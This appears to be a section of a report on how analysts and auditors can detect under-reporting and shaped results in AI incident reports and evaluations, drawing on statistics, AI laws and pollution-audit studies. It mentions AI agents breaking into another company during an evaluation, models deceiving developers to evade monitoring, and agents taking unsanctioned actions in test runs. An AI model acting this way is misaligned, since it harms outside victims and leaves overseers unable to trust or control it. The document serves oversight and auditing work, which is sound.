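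Suppose a developer reports 60 internal incidents and 6 break-ins at other companies in one year. A new rule then makes high counts embarrassing, and the next year the developer reports 20 internal incidents and 6 break-ins. If the developer had made its agents safer overall, both numbers should have fallen. Only the internal count fell, which lowered the ratio of internal incidents to break-ins from 10 to about 3.3, so the developer may have stopped reporting many of its internal incidents.

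The evidence is weaker than it looks. The standard error of the change in the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/60 + 1/6 + 1/20 + 1/6) = 0.63

and the change itself is ln 3 = 1.10. Dividing the change by its standard error gives 1.74, with a p-value of 0.08. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two sixes. With four times as many incidents of each kind, the same drop would give 3.47 and a p-value of 0.0005. A comparison category has to be hard to hide, but serious incidents of that kind are usually rare, which limits the power of the test.

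Analysts can also compare incident counts at neighbouring levels of severity. They could calculate the ratio between levels from a developer's records before a rule came in, then check whether later reports depart from it. No fixed ratio is likely to hold for all AI systems. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer, proposed one for workplaces, with 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury, but later researchers disputed it.

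Suppose the number of incidents used to halve at each step up in severity, with 40, 20, 10 and 5 at levels one to four. Then a regulator makes everything from level three upwards reportable, and the numbers become 40, 27, 3 and 5. The total is still 75, so this looks like reclassification from level three to level two. At the old ratio, ten of the 30 incidents at those two levels should be at level three, and the chance of three or fewer is about 0.003. The analyst needs the developer's full log to run this test, because an outsider who received only the reportable incidents would see 8 instead of 15 and might conclude that the developer had become safer.

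An unexpected number of zeros can reveal companies that don't report at all. Suppose seven of twelve developers report no incidents in a year, and the other five report 12 between them, or 2.4 each. If all twelve had the same expected count μ, the average among those with at least one report should be

μ / (1 − e^(−μ))

which equals 2.4 when μ is about 2.1. A developer with that expected count has a 12% chance of reporting zero, so one or two of the twelve should do so. Seven or more zeros would happen only about twice in 10,000 trials, ignoring the uncertainty in μ.

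This calculation assumes equal exposure, but some AI developers have far more users than others. If each of the seven companies that reported zero ran so few agents that its expected number of incidents was 0.1, honest reports from all seven would be zero about half the time. The test also can't detect uniform under-reporting. If every developer leaves out half of its incidents at random, the counts still follow a Poisson distribution with half the mean, so the omissions don't create more zeros than that mean predicts.

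### Two overlapping lists

A second, independent list of incidents gives direct information about q. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose a developer's log contains 30 incidents and outside researchers have listed 20, with 8 incidents on both lists. The developer recorded 8 of the researchers' 20, or 40%. If it recorded 40% of all incidents, there must have been 30/0.4 = 75. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and Chapman's formula corrects for that:

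N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of incidents on both. The estimated total is 31 × 21 / 9 − 1 ≈ 71. The lists contain 42 different incidents, so about 29 are on neither.

The usual standard error is

√[ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)) ]

which is 14.6 here. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 43 to 100 incidents. At the lower end almost nothing is missing, while at the upper end more than half of the incidents are.

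The larger problem is that the estimate assumes the lists are independent. A dramatic incident is more likely to appear on both, because staff notice it and journalists write about it. Researchers may also learn of an incident from the developer. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The opposite happens if a developer reports only incidents that outsiders have already found by a different route, or if the two lists specialise in different kinds of incident.

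The size of the bias is easy to calculate. There are 8 incidents on both lists, 22 only on the developer's and 12 only on the researchers'. Let θ be the odds ratio, which compares the odds of appearing on the developer's list for incidents that the researchers found and for those they missed. If the lists are independent, θ is 1. The number of incidents on neither list is then θ × 22 × 12 / 8, or 33θ:

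| Odds ratio θ | Relation between the lists | Incidents on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Negative | 17 | 59 |
| 1 | Independent | 33 | 75 |
| 2 | Positive | 66 | 108 |
| 3 | Strongly positive | 99 | 141 |

θ can't be estimated from the two lists alone, because that requires the number of incidents on neither list. The analyst has to argue for a value or report a range. Splitting the incidents by severity can remove some of the dependence if severity explains why the same incidents appear on both lists. A third list would let the analyst estimate the dependence between each pair of lists, but only by assuming that there is no three-way interaction.

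Matching errors can also change the estimate a lot. If two of the eight incidents that appear on both lists are described too vaguely to be matched, the overlap falls to six and Chapman's estimate rises from 71 to 92. Both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.

California's government may soon have two lists of incidents that it could compare to check for under-reporting, if there are enough reports. Under SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, the Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports from both developers and the public. Outsiders could not make the comparison because both kinds of report are confidential. CalMatters (2025) notes that nobody can get the contents through a public records request, and that even legislators may receive versions with companies' trade secrets removed.

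### What developers must report

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text of SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

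- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.
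- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, and Arnold and Llerena say that Illinois does too. The European Union has a broader list. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how they can comply.

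| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes an event reportable | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | Same as California | Serious harm, including disrupted infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it becomes aware of the incident |

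Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company must report a disruption even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

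None of these rules limits the number of incidents, so they have no direct equivalent of China's targets. Their thresholds apply to the severity of each incident, which developers are the first to judge. In California, a company whose agents carry out two attacks, each causing $600 million of damage, could count them as one incident or two. If it counts them as two, each falls below the $1 billion threshold. A histogram of damages might show a gap just above the threshold, but testing for one would require data from many such disasters.

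The Hugging Face attack shows how much the fourth category depends on judgement. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the other three categories don't apply. Arnold and Llerena go through the fourth category's conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish their task. The evaluation was designed to test hacking skill, but apparently not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, since a breach with limited financial damage is far from catastrophic. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, so a zero in the official count would not mean that the company had hidden it.

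Definitions of an incident can differ even within one law. The definition in SB 53's whistleblower protections includes thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*), but companies don't have to report such thefts under the first category of the main definition. An analyst comparing employees' reports with company reports would have to remove these cases first, or the company would appear to be hiding incidents it has no duty to report.

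In Europe, the deadline for reporting an incident can depend on how the company categorizes it. A company has five days to report an agent's break-in if it describes it as a cybersecurity breach, but may have 15 if it describes the result as serious damage to property. Companies also have a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the European Commission's draft guidance on that duty doesn't deal with general-purpose models. Two companies could therefore report the same event under different rules.

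The laws also affect the incentive to report. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. In the model of the reporter's choice, these fines make hiding an incident more costly if somebody might find out. The European Commission has taken a gentler approach by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, the companies that disclose the most will attract the most scrutiny.

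### The first official counts

Outsiders have almost nothing to test yet. California's first summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. In August 2026, the entry for California's summary in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. The California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers submit their reports, also gave no count at that time.

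These summaries will combine all developers and omit their names, so an analyst can't use them to look for unexpected zeros or compare severity ratios between companies. The reporting form must collect the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting rules, the form isn't required to collect the date of discovery or the exposure data needed to calculate a rate.

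The definition is so narrow that California's first count could easily be zero. The 95% upper limit on the expected number of reports would then be about three, as with a safety test that finds no failures. If developers report only half of the qualifying incidents, the limit on the expected number of incidents is about six. That limit doesn't cover events that may not qualify, such as the Hugging Face attack.

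The definition may soon change. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Their recommendations, published on 16 November, include widening reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The recommendations are not binding (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*) and need the legislature's approval.

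If California adopts the new incident definitions, the count will probably rise even if AI systems become no more dangerous. Analysts could still compare counts from before and after the change if the state classified each incident under both the old and new definitions. The incidents that met the old definition would form a continuous series, and a sudden fall in that series would suggest that developers were moving events into the new, less serious categories.

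### Actions, runs and incidents

Even an honest count depends on what the reporter treats as one incident. In August 2026 AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The same results give several different headlines:

| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | 15.6 per 100 runs |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 | 8.2% of runs |
| Unsanctioned actions per affected run | 19 in 10 runs | 1.9 |

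A developer with a ceiling of ten incidents would stay within it by counting runs but far exceed it by counting actions. Both units are valid, because the number of runs shows how often something goes wrong, while the number of actions better indicates how much an agent does once it has started.

The actions in AISI's results were also clustered. If 19 actions had fallen at random across 122 runs, about 18 runs should have contained at least one. Only ten did, so an agent that had taken one unsanctioned action was more likely to take another. Treating the 19 actions as independent would exaggerate how much information they contain. Counting affected runs instead avoids this problem if the runs are independent. The 95% confidence interval for the share of affected runs is roughly 4 to 14%.

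A developer can manipulate the denominator just as easily. If it divided each of these runs into four shorter ones, it would have 488 runs. Between 10 and 19 of them would contain an unsanctioned action, so the share of affected runs would fall from 8.2% to between 2.0% and 3.9%, even though the agents did the same things. A rate per hour of activity would be harder to manipulate this way, although a faster model can do more in an hour.

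SB 53 doesn't settle what counts as one incident. A developer has to report any critical safety incident that concerns "one or more" of its models, so the Hugging Face attack, whose agents ran on two models, could appear as a single incident. That seems reasonable for a regulator that wants to know about attacks, but a summary that counted the attack and a single agent's mistake as one incident each would give them equal weight. Publishing the number of incidents, affected runs and actions together would let readers choose the unit that suits their question.

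### Late discovery and late reports

Deadlines also create thresholds. Under a 15-day rule, an analyst could make a histogram of the days between discovery and report, and look for a spike at 15 and a gap just after it. The spike alone would mean little, because people often finish paperwork on the day it is due. Internal alerts that regularly came weeks before developers' recorded discovery dates would be more suspicious. New York's rule leaves less room for recording discovery late, since the deadline can run from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, before any formal conclusion.

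One of OpenAI's incidents in 2026, the breach of an online portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, shows how long discovery and reporting can each take. The breach happened in June, OpenAI found it in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September. That was 72 to 101 days after the breach but only 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found it, depending on the exact dates. If California's 15-day limit had applied, the report would have been on time if OpenAI had found the breach on 26 August or later, and 25 days late if it had found it on 1 August. It is also unclear whether the breach would have met the law's narrow definition of an incident.

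The delay also affects the trend in incident counts. An analyst would count the breach in the second quarter if they dated it by when it happened, but in the third if they dated it by discovery or disclosure. Anyone who counted second-quarter incidents in July would have missed it. Recent periods therefore tend to look safer than they were, even when every company reports honestly.

Epidemiologists correct for this with the delays in earlier data. If F is the share of incidents that have normally been reported after a given time, then

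estimated incidents = reports so far / F

If a company has reported 12 incidents from the last quarter, and 60% of a quarter's incidents are normally reported by this point, the estimated total is 20. This estimate will be too low if the company has started to delay its reports, because the 60% figure comes from a time when it reported faster. An analyst can check for delays by saving each published count and comparing it with later versions. For example, the count for the second quarter might be 12 in July and 20 by December. If counts for earlier quarters grew by only two or three over the same length of time, either the company has become slower to report or its agents' actions have become harder to detect.

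## Checking reports against audits and independent measurements

Incident counts alone can't show why a company's reports arrive later than before, and jumps at thresholds or unlikely numbers of zeros don't show their cause either. Finding the cause requires inspecting the records behind the numbers or measuring the same thing again.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 10% of reporters shape their numbers. A test flags 60% of those who do (its power) and 5% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). Among 1,000 reporters, 100 shape their numbers and the test flags 60 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 honest ones. Only 60 of the 105 flags, or 57%, are correct. In general,

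share of flags that are correct = s × w / (s × w + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of reporters who shape their numbers, w is the power and f is the false-positive rate. The answer depends heavily on s:

| Reporters who shape their numbers | Flags that are correct | Unflagged reporters who shape their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 39% | 2% |
| 10% | 57% | 4% |
| 20% | 75% | 10% |
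| 50% | 92% | 30% |

Nobody knows which row describes AI developers. An investigator who trusts most companies and one who suspects half of them can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same flag. Lower power also makes flags less reliable. If the test detects only 20% of the shapers and the false-positive rate stays the same, the 57% falls to 31%.

A second check can greatly reduce false accusations. Suppose auditors examine all 105 flagged reporters, correctly identify 90% of the shapers and wrongly accuse 2% of the honest reporters. They will accuse 54 shapers and about one honest reporter, so 98% of their accusations will be correct. This works only if the audit's mistakes are unrelated to the test's. An auditor who sees only transcripts the developer selected may repeat the test's mistakes.

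This arithmetic applies to tests of individual reporters. A density test on pooled scores can show that some scores probably moved, but not whose.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

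Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old ones:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
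- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. These are the results for airborne particles, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre:

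| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors put only 7% of plants over the limit, while the rechecks put 59% over it.

A density test on the auditors' readings alone would probably have found the cluster below the limit, but not its cause. Plants might have cut their emissions just enough to pass, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. The rechecks contradict both explanations, because the real emissions didn't cluster there.

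Some false readings made clean plants look dirtier than they were. The rechecks produced more very low readings than the audits did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a narrow pass may have been cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low value. An AI developer's staff could take a similar shortcut by copying last year's score into a new system card.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the rechecks under the old rules were within the limit, but auditors reported passes about 29 percentage points more often. The new rules reduced that excess by 23 points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm's reports were 18 points less likely to show a pass at plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

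About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator treated them most harshly. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, which is barely significant, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

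The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that each change depends on the others. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can keep the money and invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with some checks.

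Two years is also a short time, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. The new rules did not solve the problem of missing reports either. Around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and there are signs that the dirtiest plants under the old rules were among them.

### Blue-sky days in China

*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) had no repeat readings like those the colleges in Gujarat could take at the same chimney, so it relied on other measurements of roughly the same thing. It examines the daily air pollution index that local officials reported for 37 large Chinese cities between 2000 and 2009. The index runs from 0 to 500, and a day at 100 or below counts as a "blue sky day". From 2003, a city could win a national environmental award only if at least 80% of its days were blue sky days. The government raised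 this threshold to 85% in 2007.

The cities reported an index of 99 on 1,367 days, 100 on 1,005 days and 101 on 509 days. McCrary's test estimates a drop of 0.776 in log density at this threshold, with a standard error of 0.029, so the density just above 100 was less than half the density just below. The drop grew from 0.409 in 2000–2002 to 0.958 in 2003–2006, after the 80% rule came in. It was 1.568 for cities that won the award, counting from the year before they won it, compared with 0.536 for all other observations.

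The index formula alone doesn't seem to explain the jump at 100. Officials convert pollutant concentrations into index points with a formula whose slope changes at certain index values, which can produce a jump without any cheating. For the particles known as PM10, each index point covers about 1 microgram per cubic metre below an index of 50 and 2 micrograms above it, so the formula accounts for part of a separate jump at 50. But each point covers 2 micrograms on both sides of 100. PM10 was the main pollutant on 73% of the days, and when Chen and colleagues converted the index on those days back into concentrations, they still found a jump of −0.638.

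Satellite measurements of haze had no jump on days when the index was near 100, or anywhere else. If cities had really kept their air quality just below the threshold, those data might have contained some trace of it. Visibility readings from weather stations were less helpful as a control because the human observers who make them favour round numbers, which produces jumps at multiples of five kilometres.

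The official index was still informative. After controlling for weather, city and date, a 10% higher index was associated with about 4% lower visibility and a 4% higher satellite haze reading. These relationships didn't clearly weaken near 100. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out manipulation, because an official who reports 105 as 100, 104 as 99 and 101 as 96 still ranks the days correctly.

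Counts of results that meet a threshold deserve suspicion, but the underlying values may still be informative. Beijing's total of blue-sky days rose from 274 in 2008 to 285 in 2009, but in the researchers' data the average pollution index on blue-sky days also rose, from 65.6 to 71.1, meaning the air on those days was dirtier. If an AI developer reports a refusal rate of 90.2%, that is weak evidence that the true rate is 90.2% rather than 89%, but much better evidence that the model refuses more requests than one with a reported rate of 60%.

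How much information manipulated reports still contain depends on how they were manipulated. In China, officials seem to have made fairly small changes near one value, perhaps because residents could see the smog. In Gujarat, auditors gave nearly three quarters of plants almost the same particle reading, and the regulator considered the audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement. Only an outside measurement can show which kind of manipulation has occurred. *Local monitoring stations under report air pollution in China* describes a more direct comparison, which found statistically significant differences between local government stations and monitors at US embassies and consulates in five large cities. Some of the difference could come from location, since one monitor may be closer to a busy road than the other.

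### Rerunning a developer's tests

The closest equivalent for AI is an outsider rerunning the developer's test on the same model. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished maths problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. With a few hundred problems, the gap is too large to be chance, but innocent differences between the tests might explain it. Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used stronger supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. The released model was also not the one OpenAI had tested in December.

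The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, is easier to interpret because ARC Prize ran the model with both harnesses. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's advertised score and a Standard rerun might have suspected a more serious problem than a difference in harnesses.

Before treating a gap as suspicious, an investigator should rule out at least these causes:

- **Prompts.** The two testers may have worded the instructions differently or given the model different examples.
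- **Tools.** One tester may have let the model search the web, run code or keep its earlier reasoning.
- **Model version.** Companies update models under the same name, and outsiders sometimes test an early version, as they did with Grok 4.20.
- **Compute budget.** One tester may have allowed more reasoning, which made a large difference to Astra's score on the Standard harness.
- **Questions and scoring.** The benchmark may have changed between the two tests, or the graders may have judged the same answer differently.

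Even with identical settings, two runs will differ by chance. Suppose a developer reports 140 correct answers out of 200, or 70%, and an outsider gets 128, or 64%. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of 4.7 points and a p-value of 0.20. Comparing the runs question by question gives a more powerful test. Suppose 20 questions were right only in the developer's run and 8 only in the outsider's. The other 172 had the same result in both runs, so they don't help to distinguish them. If the runs differ only by chance, each of the 28 is equally likely to favour either side, and a split at least this uneven in either direction has a probability of 0.036. System cards rarely contain the per-question results needed for this test.

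Honest developers may often get higher scores than outside testers because they know how to get the best out of their own models, so the average gap is a poor measure of strategic reporting. It would be better to compare the gap on tests that have consequences for the developer with the gap on tests that don't. If a developer beats the outside rerun by 4 points on tests without consequences and by 9 points on tests that decide whether it can release a model, the extra 5 points need explaining. On tests of dangerous abilities, the developer benefits from a low score, so the warning sign is a higher score from outsiders.

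A clean result from an outside tester can also mean little. Kaur shows that its value depends on how much the test's likely outcome differs between safe and unsafe models. Suppose a team's attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence. If the attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. An auditor should therefore report how the method performs on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

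### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Most outside tests of AI models lack at least one of the protections in the Gujarat experiment. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Not charging a fee removes one source of conflict of interest, but METR still needs the company's cooperation to see an unreleased model. It also wasn't assigned to OpenAI at random, and nobody routinely repeats its measurements.

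Taxpayers fund the tests that AISI and CAISI run, so a developer can't pressure these government bodies by threatening to take its fee elsewhere. The developer may still be able to decide how early the testers get access and what they see. This matters because testers can't check a result from a more capable internal model by testing the public one.

The law does little to change this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. The company still appoints the evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules.

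A closer copy of the Gujarat experiment would have developers pay into a common fund, a regulator assign evaluators, and a second team repeat a random share of the tests. Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms did much the same work. Few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when taking on a new client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments seem a sensible compromise for AI evaluation too.

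### When misreporting stops paying

Audits can also deter shaping before it happens. Suppose that a false report brings the developer a gain V if nobody discovers it and a penalty L if somebody does, and that the probability of detection is p. The expected value of misreporting is

(1 − p)V − pL

which is negative when

p(V + L) > V

or, equivalently, when p is greater than V / (V + L). The size of the penalty relative to the gain therefore determines how many reports a regulator must check:

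| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Detection probability must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

If hiding an incident were worth $10 million to a company, New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first failure to report would deter it only if the probability of detection were above 91%. At $3 million, the maximum for later failures, the threshold is 77%. The loss from being caught also includes lost customers and contracts, which may well matter more than the fine.

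The probability of detection, p, is usually lower than the share of reports that auditors check. If they check 20% of reports and a check exposes a false report 60% of the time, p is 12%, and the penalty has to be more than seven times the gain. But a company that files many false reports risks detection with each one. If each has a 20% chance of being detected, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will be.

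Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, add the cost of producing a report. The formula they print has the two costs the wrong way round, but the payoffs they start from lead to

p(V + L) ≥ V + (cost of an honest report − cost of a false one)

Honest reporting is harder to enforce when it costs more. In Gujarat, taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the readings. The expected penalty would have to be at least that much to deter even an auditor with nothing else to gain from lying. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty itself would have to be at least 130,000 rupees, nearly three times the fee for an audit. A fine of that size may be unrealistic, but losing the right to work as an auditor could cost as much.

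Bańka and Chudziak ran a simulation in which one AI agent proposed trades and another checked some of its claims at random. They report that few bad trades got through, even when the second agent could check very little, partly because it rejected borderline proposals that came without checkable claims. A regulator could apply the same rule by treating a missing log as a failed test. But the agents were two copies of a language model in an invented market, so the simulation isn't strong evidence about how companies would behave.

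### Tests that remove the reward for luck

With a pass mark, a small change in the score can bring a large reward. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies regulations that avoid this. The developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn depending on the evidence from a test. The regulator designs the licences so that a developer expects to lose money under every licence if its model breaks the rule, and to profit under at least one if its model complies.

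To enforce a rule that a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests, the regulator could charge a fee of 9 and pay the developer 10 times the share of test requests that the model refuses. If the model's true refusal rate is 89%, the developer earns 8.9 on average and loses 0.1 after the fee. At 91%, it earns 9.1 on average and gains 0.1. With an ordinary pass mark, the developer with the 89% model had about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five runs. With the fee, it loses money on average on each run, so extra attempts don't help.

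In their main result, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist for a rule only if its set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convex means, roughly, that mixing two failing models always gives another failing model. The 90% rule meets this condition, since if two models have refusal rates of 85% and 89%, the refusal rate of a random mixture of them can't exceed 89%.

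Checklists often let a developer pass by mixing models that would each fail. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests in English and more than 90% in Hindi. One model refuses 100% in English and 84% in Hindi, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, refuses 92% in both languages and passes without improving either model. The regulator could design licences that exclude such mixtures, but it would then also reject an honest developer whose single model refuses 92% in each language. This is a serious limitation because many safety policies are checklists. The mixture may not always be an evasion, though, since users would get a service that refuses 92% of dangerous requests in either language.

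The theory also assumes that developers know roughly how their models will perform and want to maximise their expected profit. More importantly, it assumes that the evidence is genuine. If a developer runs the test itself and submits only its best result, the licence rewards selective reporting, just as a pass mark does. To prevent this, a regulator would have to sample the requests and run the test itself, or audit the developer's records.

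### What an auditor would need on file

Audits months later depend on what staff recorded at the time. These records would make most of the checks possible:

| Record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, prompts, tools and compute budget | Whether a rerun measures the same thing |
| Every run, with its date, including stopped and discarded runs | Whether staff selected among runs |
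| The raw answer and the verdict on each question | Changed verdicts, faulty graders and differences from a rerun |
| The dates when the company fixed its threshold and scoring rule | Whether the rule came before the result |
| Each incident's dates, original category and later changes | Late reports and one-sided reclassification |
| Who chose and paid the evaluator, and who could block publication | How independent the evaluation was |

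Companies have reasons not to publish all of this, since raw answers from a weapons test could help an attacker and a public benchmark soon ends up in training data. They can keep the files private and publish a hash of each one on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the file since the hash was published.

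The hash can't show that the log was complete. Someone who ran a test five times could log only one run and hash that log. To catch this, the auditor needs a record that the evaluation staff don't control, such as the computing bill, which would include the other four runs.
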